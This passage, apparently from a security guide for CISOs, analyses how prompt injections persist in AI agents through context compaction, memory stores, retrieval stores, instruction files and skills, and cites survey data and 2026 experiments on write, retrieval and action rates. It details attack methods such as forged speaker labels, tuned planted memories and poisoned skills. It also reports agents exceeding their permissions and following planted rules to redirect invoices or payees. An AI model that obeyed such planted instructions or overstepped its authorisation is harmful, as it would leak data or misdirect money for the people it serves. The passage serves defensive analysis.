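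Figures also change as people repeat them. NeuralTrust asked about a "security incident" and then wrote of a "breach". It also asked what a significant incident could cost, and 40% of respondents guessed between $1 million and $10 million. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* attributed those guesses to organisations that had suffered a breach, which turned a hypothetical cost into an apparent loss. Check Point's own press release, *AI Adoption Creates Critical Cloud Security Gaps for Enterprises*, added the 24% who suspected an incident to the 54% who had confirmed one, and placed all 78% in the past year, although the printed question set no time limit.

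### What do the surveys agree on?

Surveys from several sponsors find that companies deploy agents before they can secure them. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* cites a Cisco report in which most organisations planned to use agents, but only 29% said they were prepared to secure them. The article gives neither the sample size nor the question asked. In Check Point's survey, 64% of respondents had agents in pilot or production, while 20% said their application security controls covered agents. Zeltser found that the parts of a system that make agents possible, including their credentials and the data they read, were the least likely to have dedicated controls.

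Many security leaders also don't know what their agents can access. Okta asked respondents how far they agreed with statements such as "I know where my agents are" and "I know what my agents can do". Fewer than half were confident that they could identify every agent (47%), control what agents could access (46%) or authorise individual actions (45%), and fewer than 30% agreed strongly. In a Palo Alto Networks survey, summarised in Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct what an agent had done. One cause is that many engineers (53%) log an agent's actions under their own identities or access tokens, so an investigator may struggle to tell whether the engineer or the agent acted.

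The Cloud Security Alliance found that agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" at 53% of organisations. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a similar result from the research firm EMA. An agent can exceed its permissions without any attacker, so these figures are better evidence of the damage an injection could do than of how often injections occur.

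Agreement among vendors is weak evidence by itself. Okta sells identity management for agents, and a company that sells monitoring has a commercial reason to ask about monitoring. But O'Reilly does not depend on selling access controls, and its respondents' top worry about agents was excessive permissions or the lack of a clear owner. The finding also comes from fairly concrete questions, which tend to produce less flattering answers than general ones. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 97% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could carry out a strategy for securing their AI, but only 36% said they could monitor how AI behaved in production.

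The overall pattern is more reliable than the breakdowns by country or maturity that sponsors publish. Okta reports that only 12% of US security leaders feel fully aligned with their board on AI risk, but Americans made up 14.1% of its sample, or about 43 people, so the 12% represents about five people.

Security executives give a similar account in a briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium, which is named after a security standard for AI agents. More than 40 executives contributed, including the CISOs of Confluent, Elastic, UiPath and Deutsche Börse, according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*. They describe agents with too much access causing damage during normal operation, and staff pasting source code and customer records into personal chatbot accounts. They also say prompt injection moved from academic research into "recurring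 production incidents" during 2025.

That statement about real attacks is stronger than the surveys can support, and it comes from people in a position to know. Help Net Security's account of the briefing doesn't identify any victims or give the number of incidents. At least one of the briefing's statistics comes from another survey, by EY, so a CISO who treats the briefing's figures as independent evidence may count the same answers twice.

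The surveys contain almost nothing on attacks that work through stored or lingering text. Cognizant asked about "context poisoning", which roughly means planting false or hostile material in the information a model uses. It reports that 26% of leaders considered this a top concern and 92% had experienced it, but the 92% figure is higher than the share who had experienced any AI incident.

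## How does untrusted text stay active after an AI system has read it?

A language model keeps nothing from one output to the next. The software around it supplies all the text for each step, so an injected instruction stays active as long as that software can put it, or something derived from it, back into the context window.

| Where the text is kept | When the model reads it again | What removes it |
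|---|---|---|
| Context window | At every later step of the session | The session ends, or the software condenses the conversation |
| Summary of the session | At every step after the original has gone | The session ends, unless the software saves the summary |
| Persistent memory | When a later request seems related, or in every session | Someone deletes the entry, or it expires |
| Document store | When a search finds it | Someone removes the document |
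| Instruction file | At the start of every session | Someone edits the file |
| Add-on skill | When a task matches the skill | Someone uninstalls it |

### Within one session

Suppose an accounts team uses an agent that reads email and sends invoices. A clerk asks it to summarise the morning's messages, then chase late payments, then send the month's invoices. One message, from an attacker, contains a rule that all future invoices should also go to an outside address. The rule can do little harm while the agent is only summarising. But agents commonly add everything a tool returns to the context window, as Promptfoo's *Persistent Agent Context Injection* explains, so the model processes the planted text again at every later step. The rule is still there when the agent starts sending invoices, and it is now relevant, so the agent's safe behaviour just after reading the email was little evidence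 that it would stay safe.

When a long session fills the context window, the software has a model summarise the conversation, then discards the original and continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. The summary might leave out the attacker's rule, but it is meant to keep whatever the unfinished work needs, and a rule about invoices looks useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers can improve their chances. They can repeat a claim, because summarising models treat repetition as a sign of importance, or pad their text so that the window fills while the planted passage is still in it.

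Compaction can also change who the text appears to come from. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software put the summary back into the conversation as a message from the user. The paper then tested the effect on Progent, a defence that works out what an agent may do from the user's request. Progent was set to do this afresh for each request. In the paper's example, a customer asks a banking agent about spending in March, and the agent reads a transaction that contains an order to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because a question about spending doesn't call for one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits a transfer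 to the attacker's account.

Some coding agents lose track of who said what even before the model writes the summary. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested the summarising components of nine such agents. Five of them, including Cline and OpenHands, turn the conversation into one long string and mark each speaker with a plain text label. An attacker can put the same label in a web page, followed by a false statement that the user has already approved some action. The summarising model is meant to list the user's instructions, so it copies that line into the list. This happened in at least 87% of trials with those five tools and in none with the other four, which record the speaker in a separate field that a web page can't alter. The forged text often appeared in their summaries too, but it was attributed to a document.

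Codex, one of those four, keeps the speakers separate while the model writes the summary. But when it compacted locally, Fei and colleagues saw it put the finished summary back as a user message, which loses the distinction between speakers. A CISO who asks a vendor whether compaction preserves the source of text needs an answer for both steps.

### Write, retrieve and act

An attack can affect a later session only if it gets through three stages. The system must save the planted text, or something derived from it, to storage that outlasts the session. A later session must then retrieve it into the context window, and the model must act on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measures each stage separately.

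In the invoice example, the clerk asks for a summary of the email, and the assistant saves the forwarding rule as a preference of the accounts team. It forwards nothing yet, and the summary may be accurate. Three weeks later, in a new session, the clerk asks it to send an invoice to a customer. The memory system searches for entries about invoices and adds the rule to the context window, although the email is not in the conversation. The assistant copies the invoice to the attacker, and may do the same with the next one. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes this pattern, in which a planted memory has no effect until the user makes an ordinary request, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting.

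The attacker doesn't need to know when that request will come, since an accounts team, for example, is certain to mention invoices eventually. Memory systems generally rank entries by their similarity to the request, and *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this ranking doesn't check whether an entry is trustworthy. Pulipaka and colleagues also had a language model reword planted memories to resemble the requests that users were likely to make.

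Since all three stages have to succeed, the chance that the attack works on one later request is

P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

If each of the three stages succeeded 80% of the time, the whole attack would succeed only about 51% of the time. A high success rate at one stage can therefore make an attack look more reliable than it is. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point. But an entry that has no effect on one request stays in storage and could affect the next.

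The delay makes these attacks harder to catch in testing. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction, and evaluations that judged each step separately could miss them until their effects appeared.

### The comparison with cross-site scripting

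Web security has a close precedent for stored attacks. In cross-site scripting, a website passes an attacker's code to a visitor, whose browser runs it as though it belonged to the site. Acunetix's *Types of XSS* describes two common forms. In reflected cross-site scripting, the victim clicks a link that contains the code, the website includes the code in its reply, and the browser runs it immediately. In stored cross-site scripting, the attacker puts the code in something the website saves, such as a forum comment, and it runs in the browser of anyone who later opens the page.

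A prompt injection that takes effect in the session where it arrives resembles reflected cross-site scripting. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the name "cross-session stored prompt injection" for the kind that persists across sessions. As with stored cross-site scripting, the attacker plants the text once and doesn't have to be present when it takes effect. Both direct and indirect prompt injections can persist this way, because how the text arrived doesn't determine how long the system keeps it.

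The comparison is weaker on how reliably the attack works and how it can be prevented. A browser runs a stored script as the attacker wrote it, whereas a memory system may paraphrase the planted text or never retrieve it, and the model may not follow it. Website developers can neutralise the special characters that mark code, such as angle brackets, as the university course text *Cross Site Scripting* explains. An instruction in English has no such characters, which also undermines the comparison with SQL injection.

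### Memories that the system writes itself

In assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model saves a memory by calling a tool. Outside text can trigger that call with an explicit instruction, but may not need one. Dash and colleagues note that developers often give the model a vague standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant or important. The model could therefore save a false claim about a supplier even if the text contains no command.

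Other products use a separate memory manager, such as Mem0, which selects what to store from the conversation. The assistant can answer normally while the manager saves the planted text. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that defences can't intervene during the conversation because the manager works separately and after the fact. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, models a similar system that writes to memory as each session ends and reads from it before the next. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrates an attack in which outside content silently altered the long-term memory of an agent built with Amazon Bedrock.

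Saving text as a memory often removes its provenance, the record of where the text came from and who could have written it. While the clerk's assistant is reading the attacker's email, the software can still identify the text as part of an outside message. The memory writer then reduces it to a short statement about how the team handles invoices. If the entry has no field for its source, it looks the same as one the clerk dictated. When the software later retrieves the entry, it presents the outsider's statement as background about the user's preferences. Pulipaka and colleagues give a milder example, in which a marketing page leaves an assistant with the false memory that its user prefers a certain brand of drink.

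An agent can also store a claim with more confidence than the user expressed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which this sometimes happened. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on them less.

Once the source is gone, no later check can reliably reconstruct it from the wording. Fei and colleagues prove this using total variation distance, the measure that Pant and colleagues applied to a model's internal representations. Let p_L be the probability that a system permits a sensitive action, such as a payment, on the basis of a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it does so on the basis of an attacker's imitation. For any system that judges by text alone,

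p_L − p_A ≤ TV,

where TV is 0 if nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases. The system must then accept imitations exactly as often as it accepts genuine records. In their experiments, leading models flagged planted instructions when they wrote summaries but rarely flagged an attacker's account number that appeared as plain data. An order addressed to an AI system looks odd in an invoice, and a bank account number doesn't.

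The missing source also makes incidents harder to investigate. Schneider's *Memory poisoning in AI agents* considers an agent that stores summaries of several weeks of email. If the agent later misbehaves, investigators may be unable to work out which email was responsible.

### Companies that plant memories to promote themselves

Businesses already use this technique for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to influence an assistant's memory. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Websites put such links behind buttons that offer an AI summary, which free tools can generate. Clicking a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction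 to remember the company as a trusted source. Noam Kochavi said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) that the researchers had been looking for a different attack when they noticed the word "remember".

These were real-world attempts, but the figure of 50 counts prompts, not altered memories. Microsoft found that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases earlier behaviour could no longer be reproduced. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that more damaging uses of memory poisoning still come mainly from security researchers.

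Unlike the invoice email, the buttons submit the company's text as the user's own message when clicked, so the text is attributed to the wrong source before it reaches memory. Training a model to treat web pages as untrusted may do little to help, because the text appears to come from the user. The prompt arrives through a link, as in reflected cross-site scripting, and then persists, as in stored cross-site scripting.

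### Searchable document stores

Text can also return without being saved to an assistant's memory. Many companies connect an assistant to a searchable store of emails, shared files or support tickets. Like Copilot, the assistant retrieves passages related to a user's request, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who gets a document into the store has completed the write stage, as the EchoLeak researchers did with a single email.

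The source is easier to trace when a store keeps the original document than when it keeps a paraphrased memory. Storing the original can also expose more people, because one hostile document may reach every employee whose questions match it. Giorgio Severi of Microsoft's AI red team similarly said on the podcast that when agents share a memory store, an attack on one agent could affect another.

Lin and colleagues cite an attack called AgentPoison that worked after altering less than 0.1% of a store. But Xie and colleagues point out that the attack assumed privileged access to the store. An outsider who can only send email has much less control over what the software indexes and how.

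### Instruction files and skills

Coding agents load instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, as standing guidance. These files load whatever the user asks for, so text planted in one is sure to pass the retrieve stage. Some agents can also edit these files. Fei and colleagues note that the next session may then load the edited file as a user message, which would give a sentence copied from a web page the same authority as the user's own words.

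Cisco showed how strongly stored text can influence Claude Code, which also keeps memory files for each project. The attack began with ordinary malicious code in an installation script, which ran after a developer asked Claude Code to set up an untrusted project and approved its offer to install the required packages. The script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine and changed the settings so that a command ran before each prompt and added its output to the context window. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt. The changes persisted across sessions, projects and restarts. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret key, it recommended putting it in the project's source code and gave no warning.

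Anthropic responded with version 2.1.50, which no longer puts user memories in the system prompt. Stored text now has less authority, but a script running with the user's permissions can still alter the files. Anthropic considers that intended behaviour and holds users responsible for vetting what they install. In Cisco's demonstration the attacker was already running code on the machine, so it is better evidence of how long stored text can last than of how an email might get into storage. Cisco's post describes changes on one machine. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with the Cisco researcher Idan Habler, also describes a danger to other users and to subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task.

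*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a Snyk scan of 3,984 skills from two marketplaces, which found 76 malicious skills, confirmed by hand. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection, which can lead an agent to accept code that a person would reject. Eight were still available when the report appeared in February 2026. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that one malicious skill had nearly 100 installations, though this doesn't show that anyone lost data.

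Snyk's (2026) detector found prompt injection in 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub, the larger marketplace. The headline on Snyk's announcement gives much larger numbers: 1,467 "malicious payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. Those figures count skills with any security flaw, including carelessly exposed passwords.

A skill can also change after someone has reviewed it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one for Moltbook that runs every few hours and downloads new versions of its own instructions, so whoever controls the website can redirect every agent that uses the skill. Some agents write their own skills from tasks they have completed. Dash and colleagues warn that if such an agent followed a planted instruction during the task, the instruction can become a step in the saved skill, and each run without an error counts as evidence that the skill works.

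Removing a malicious skill may not remove its instructions. Snyk advises users to check their agents' memory files as well, because a skill can write to those files while it is installed.

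## How often do planted instructions survive and take effect later?

Four experiments published in 2026 tested how often planted text gets through the three stages of writing, retrieval and action. Their most prominent figures, 99.8%, 96.7%, 60–89% and 55.71%, are shares of different things, including documents read, test runs completed and memories retrieved. None measures the chance that one hostile document will change what an assistant does weeks later, which is usually lower and depends heavily on whether the later request concerns the subject of the planted text.

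### Getting into memory

Pulipaka and colleagues found the highest write rates. They created 700 pairs of an ordinary document and a false memory that an attacker might want an assistant to save. The documents included news articles, court cases, emails and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does, for example by leaving a liability clause out of every job offer. The attacker controlled only the document. In each trial, a user asked an ordinary question about the document, and the researchers checked whether the assistant had saved the false memory.

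GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of the 500 trials about the user and 91.5% of the 200 about agent actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in 64.2% of the trials about the user and 6.5% of those about agent actions (13 cases, or 15 counting success by any of several versions of the attack). The other four models ranged from 67% to 99.4%.

These rates apply to a skilled attacker. One language model proposed wordings and another explained why they had failed, until the search produced a template that worked with many documents and false memories. An older attack that needed no such search succeeded in only 4.2% of the same 500 trials on GPT-5.5, though it reached 79.0% on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

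Models also differed in what they told the user when they didn't save the memory. In the trials about agent actions, Claude openly refused or pointed out the attempt in 61% of these cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 2% and otherwise almost always answered the question without telling the user that the document contained an attack.

The software around the model also affects the write rate. When a separate memory manager chose what to save, the rate for false memories about the user fell from 99.8% to 75.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% with Claude, because two models had to accept the claim instead of one. GPT-5.5's rate also dropped when the researchers gave it documents and memory tools in the formats used for Claude and Gemini. A write rate measured in one product may therefore not carry over to another product built on the same model.

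The researchers had to reconstruct some vendors' set-ups from leaked or inferred prompts, so they also tried 25 attacks by hand on live websites. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases with both ChatGPT and Claude. Because they chose those 25 from attacks that had already worked, the test confirms that the laboratory results carry over to real products, but not that Claude is as easy to fool as ChatGPT.

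Instruction files seem harder to alter than a store of facts about the user. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Code and Codex in an invented workspace for a software engineer. In early attempts, outside text rarely got the agents to rewrite their own trusted files, and the researchers suggest that the agents treat such files as more privileged. The paper gives no success rate for these attempts. The researchers then put the hostile text directly in the files, so their later results apply most directly to a company whose staff copy ready-made configuration files from the internet, or whose machines an attacker has already reached.

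*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that agents retained instructions from outside content far more readily, in 75–92% of exposures across four combinations of agent and model. The researchers tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built 288 cases from 24 attack templates and 12 business settings, and ran each case three times on every combination. In 192 cases the instruction arrives in outside content, such as an imported note or spreadsheet, and in the other 96 it comes from a colleague with few privileges.

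The study's design made retention easier, because the user's task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention and the researchers sent one follow-up in the same session if the agent hadn't saved the rule. The task is realistic, since people do tell assistants to follow the conventions in a document, but it is closer to a user unwittingly approving a rule than to an agent picking one up while summarising an email. In a smaller test without the follow-up, Claude Code with GPT-5 retained a rule in 50% of 120 cases, compared with 92% in the main study. The two sets of cases also differed, so the follow-up may not explain the whole gap.

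In *MemoryDojo*, the memory system saves information without the model having to decide to. The attacker's text appears once, in the result of a tool the agent uses for an ordinary task. With four of the five memory systems, at least a fragment of the text reached memory in about 98–99% of runs. The rate for the fifth, Mem0, was 61%, perhaps because it sometimes leaves out the attacker's instruction when selecting what to store.

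### Coming back in a later session

To test retrieval separately, Pulipaka and colleagues stored false memories alongside harmless ones and paired half of the false ones with a later request on a related subject. When a separate model picked the relevant memories, it chose the false one for 90–98% of related requests and 3–18% of unrelated ones.

A simple similarity search was much less selective with memories about agent actions. It returned them for 98–99% of unrelated requests, even though it retrieved only five of the 40 to 60 stored memories each time. Such a search always returns the closest entries, however weak the match, and an instruction about how to handle files resembles most requests to an agent. Some products skip the search and put every memory in the context window, so the model always reads the false one.

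The memory system made a large difference in *MemoryDojo* as well. After the attacker's text appeared in the first session, A-MEM retrieved at least part of it in 90% of later tasks, compared with 33% for Graphiti. A-MEM searches notes that can keep much of the original session. Graphiti keeps the original too, but its search returns short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the attack word for word, but the attack was missing from the facts it returned.

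### Acting on a retrieved memory

According to the abstract and results tables in Pulipaka and colleagues' paper, 60–89% of retrieved planted memories led an agent to do what the attacker wanted. Their introduction instead describes this range as the rate at which later sessions retrieve planted memories. The range covers only tasks related to the planted memory. On unrelated tasks, the agents acted on the memory 6–17% of the time.

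Memories designed to leak data were among the hardest to plant, but agents acted on them more often than on any other kind once they were stored. The rate was 44–67%, depending on the model, across related and unrelated tasks combined. Stored memories lose the record of where they came from, which may explain the difference.

The researchers then combined the stages for five models, using a single version of the attack. The table covers related requests, with 100 cases of each kind per model. The first four columns of figures are for false memories about the user, and the last is the combined rate for agent actions.

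| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | All three stages | All three stages, agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 60.0% |

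On unrelated requests, the combined rate was at most 1% for false memories about the user and 5% for agent actions.

Claude's 3.0% is low almost entirely because Claude refused to save the memory. It saved only three of the 100, and the agent acted on all three. In the separate test of the final stage, which had many more cases, Claude acted on 60% of the related memories it retrieved. Claude's caution therefore protects a company mainly at the write stage, and does little if a malicious skill or a different model has already written the entry.

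### A normal-looking run with the wrong payee

Wang and colleagues looked at what a victim would see. In one example, an imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers remove the note, open a new session and ask for a routine summary. The agent writes a complete summary, but names the company the attacker chose instead of the one on the expense record.

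When an agent retained a planted rule, the rule changed the later result in 59.38–76.39% of cases, depending on the combination of agent and model. Across all exposures to outside content, including those where the agent never retained the rule, the attacker's choice appeared in 285 to 360 of 576 cases per combination, or 49–63%. The researchers scored the document that the agent produced and no money moved, so the results measure bad decisions rather than losses.

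In 55.71% of the cases with a retained rule, averaged over the four combinations, the agent made the attacker's choice and completed the user's task without anomalies such as looping, contradicting itself or repeating steps without progress. Monitoring for such anomalies would miss these cases, but anyone who compared the summary with the expense record could still see the wrong payee.

The two most successful attacks were changing a configuration setting and inserting text into a shared document. Each succeeded in about 85% of cases where the agent had retained the planted rule. The attack that tried to make an agent waste resources succeeded in only 35% and caused more anomalies than any other.

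A smaller test with images measured how often an agent makes the attacker's choice without any attack, which the main study did not. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, viewed a web page and later ranked products in a new session. It put the attacker's product first in 6 of 240 cases when the page had a clean image, 96 when the image contained the planted instruction, and 102 when the same words appeared as text. The attack therefore explains nearly all of the first-place rankings that followed a planted instruction, and the instruction worked almost as well in an image as in text.

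### Hostile text that nobody removes

An agent can refuse to follow a planted instruction and still leave it in place for the next session. Gadgil and colleagues tested three instructions, each in a different file. The first told the agent to add code that prints the user's private security key, the second to install an outdated software package with known vulnerabilities, and the third to recommend a particular credit card. In the repeated-attack runs, the agent did a task that gave the instruction a chance to work, then an unrelated task, then another task like the first. Changes to the files carried over between sessions. Each model had ten runs per instruction.

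Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed the planted instruction in 16 of 60 chances (26.7%), but the instruction was still in the files at the end of 29 of 30 runs (96.7%). All 16 cases involved the outdated package, which Opus usually installed as if it were a normal part of the setup. Opus never printed the key or recommended the card. It identified both of those instructions as suspicious but left the key instruction in place every time and the card instruction in nine of ten runs. In the published example, Opus advised the user to delete the card instruction and asked for permission to do so.

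It is reasonable for a model to ask before editing a user's files, but a planted instruction stays in them until somebody acts on the warning. The next session may use a cheaper model, perhaps because the user is close to a usage limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction to print the key in six of ten first attempts and all ten second attempts. The first attempt had left behind a program containing the key-printing code, and the researchers think this precedent made the model less likely to treat the instruction as suspicious the second time. They didn't test a switch from Opus to Haiku on the same files.

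OpenAI's models edited their files more freely. GPT-5.2 deleted the key instruction in all ten runs and GPT-5.5 in eight. They also wrote new rules against exposing secrets. But GPT-5.2 also copied the instruction about the outdated package into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to run the installation. Its attack success rate was still 0% because it never ran the installation itself.

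Other low scores need the same care. Haiku installed the package in 80% of first attempts but only 10% of second attempts, mostly because the package was already there. With only ten runs, an agent that obeyed a quarter of the time would still score zero about 6% of the time. Since each instruction was in a different file, the results can't show whether the file or the instruction made the difference.

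In *MemoryDojo*, an agent that follows a planted instruction may also record what it did, and the memory system may then save that record as a new entry. Among later tasks that retrieved planted text, 18–40% retrieved at least one of these newer entries when the attacks were plainly worded, and 37–63% did when the wording was tuned to each memory system. Deleting only the original entry would leave the newer ones in place.

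### Many later tasks and a fuller memory

Most of these tests check one or two later requests, but a company's assistant may handle hundreds. *MemoryDojo* tests an agent on sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, with text planted once, in the first task. The main set has 93 sequences, each within one kind of work (office tasks, travel, banking or team chat). They contain 709 tasks in total, not counting the first in each sequence. The attacker's aims are small and easy to check, such as sending an email to a certain address or transferring $10.

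The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, first with plain wording and then with tuned wording. A language model did the tuning, using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs. The first column of figures is a share of runs, and the other two are shares of later tasks.

| Memory system | Reached memory (plain / tuned) | Retrieved (plain / tuned) | Agent did what the attacker wanted (plain / tuned) |
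|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% / 98% | 90% / 93% | 21% / 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% / 100% | 33% / 31% | 8% / 9% |
| Letta | 99% / 96% | 65% / 72% | 15% / 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% / 77% | 57% / 72% | 8% / 21% |
| Memora | 98% / 99% | 86% / 93% | 20% / 30% |

With plain wording, at most about a quarter of retrievals led to action. Tuning did more to make the agent follow retrieved text than to make the system retrieve it. In Letta, the share of retrievals that led to action rose from 24% to 64%.

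The tuned attacks were also less visible at first. The agent obeyed the planted text in 4–26% of runs in the session where it arrived, and for every memory system this was lower than the share of later tasks affected. With plain wording, the first-session rate was generally higher than the later one. A security test that covers only the first session would therefore underestimate the stronger, tuned attacks.

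The choice of memory system can matter more than the choice of model. Under the same tuned attacks, GPT-5.4 mini did what the attacker wanted in 0.3% of later tasks with Graphiti and 49% with Memora.

Rates were lower when the sequences mixed all four kinds of work, because many tasks had little to do with the planted instruction. The tuned attacks then affected 2.7–14.3% of later tasks. The researchers repeated the same mixed sequences after filling each memory with about 50 earlier conversations, and the range fell to 0–5.3%. Comparing the 0–5.3% range with the table above would exaggerate the effect of a fuller memory, because mixing the tasks had already lowered the rates.

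The planted text reached memory about as often as before, but it competed with many more harmless entries for retrieval. Memora retrieved it in 44% of later tasks instead of 74%, and Letta in 8% instead of 56%. Letta's attack rate fell to zero. The researchers suggest that Letta's existing memories influenced which new information it moved into the core memory that the model always reads. Experiments that start with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk to an assistant with a long history.

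A low rate per task can still affect many users. Even with a full memory, the agent using Memora did what the attacker wanted in only 5.3% of later tasks, but those tasks occurred in 45% of the runs. Each run had about 21 later tasks on average.

Time alone gave modest protection. When Wang and colleagues inserted four unrelated sessions between the exposure and the test, the share of cases in which Claude Code followed the planted rule fell from 35% to 30% with GPT-5 and from 25% to 20% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the mixed sequences of *MemoryDojo*, the agent using Letta still followed the planted instructions in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after they had arrived, provided its memory had started empty.

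### Why the figures differ

The results look more consistent once the unsuccessful attempts are back in the denominator.

| Experiment | How the text got into storage | What the rate is a share of | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | The assistant saved a claim from a document | Related later requests, including those where nothing was saved | 41–74% for behaviour, 3–66% for agent actions |
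| Wang and colleagues | The user asked the agent to adopt a convention | All exposures to outside content | 49–63% |
| Gadgil and colleagues | The researchers put it in a file | All chances to obey in repeated-attack runs | 15–47% |
| *MemoryDojo* | The memory system processed a finished session | All later tasks in one kind of work | 8–46% |

Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of later requests. Wang and colleagues wrote each later task to require the decision the attacker wanted to change, and the table's rates from Pulipaka and colleagues cover only related requests. Weighting Pulipaka and colleagues' related and unrelated requests equally would reduce the ranges to 21–37% for behaviour and about 2–35% for agent actions, close to the results in *MemoryDojo*. Wang and colleagues also tested relevance directly. When the option the attacker promoted had little to do with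 the user's request, OpenClaw's rate fell from 45% to 20% and Claude Code's from 35% to 15%.

The studies appear to conflict most on Claude Code. Gadgil and colleagues could rarely get outside text into its trusted files, while Wang and colleagues found that it retained most outside rules. But Gadgil and colleagues ran Anthropic's models and tried to change instruction files. Wang and colleagues ran two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had the user ask for the rules. The content matters too, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved most false claims about a user but very few instructions for an agent. A CISO can't apply a rate from one of these studies to a product without checking who decides what to save, which model makes that decision and what else is in memory.

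All four experiments also begin after hostile text has reached the agent or its files, and in two of them an automated search has already improved the wording. None of them measures how often attackers get that far against a company.

Cisco's 92% figure for attacks spread over several conversation turns doesn't belong in this comparison because the attacker is present throughout and nothing has to survive in storage. The figure is evidence that jailbreaks can wear down a model's refusals during a long conversation.

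## How is the risk of one deployment assessed, and what does persistence change?

The harm from prompt injection depends on what outsiders can put in front of the model and what the model can then do, so a CISO can't infer a deployment's risk from a published attack rate. For example, an imaginary wholesaler's accounts team uses an assistant to handle supplier email. The assistant reads a shared mailbox, opens attached invoices, looks up each supplier's record and purchase order, drafts a payment in the finance system and replies to the supplier. A clerk approves every payment before it goes to the bank. In the first version, the assistant has no persistent memory. It handles each email in a new session, and the software carries nothing over to the next.

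### Listing what the assistant reads, reaches and does

Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can write to the assistant, so the untrusted content includes the body of every email, the attachments, any quoted earlier messages and the words inside images. It also includes text from outsiders that the company has stored, such as the notes in a supplier's record. Email from a known supplier is untrusted too, because a criminal may have taken over the supplier's account.

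The private data is everything in the mailbox, including suppliers' bank details, contract prices and payment history. The assistant can draft payments and send email. Suppose it can also update a supplier's record when an address or bank account changes.

Describing these actions as business effects helps because software permissions can be misleading. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for CISOs, gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within the rules, so each technical check passes, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. The agent makes this mistake without an attacker, but an attacker could try to cause it with an email that makes a renewal look urgent.

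The guide calls everything an agent can access or do its "reachable surface". The "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible with the controls in force, and the "maximum completed effect" is the worst outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. At the wholesaler, the clerk has to make a decision before a payment goes out, but not before the assistant sends an email or changes a supplier's record. The assistant could therefore send contract prices to a stranger, or replace a supplier's bank account number, before anyone checked.

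### Giving the attacker the assistant's tools

The CISO can use that list to assess the risk by applying David C's worst-case rule, which is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the same tools and ask what the attacker would do with them.

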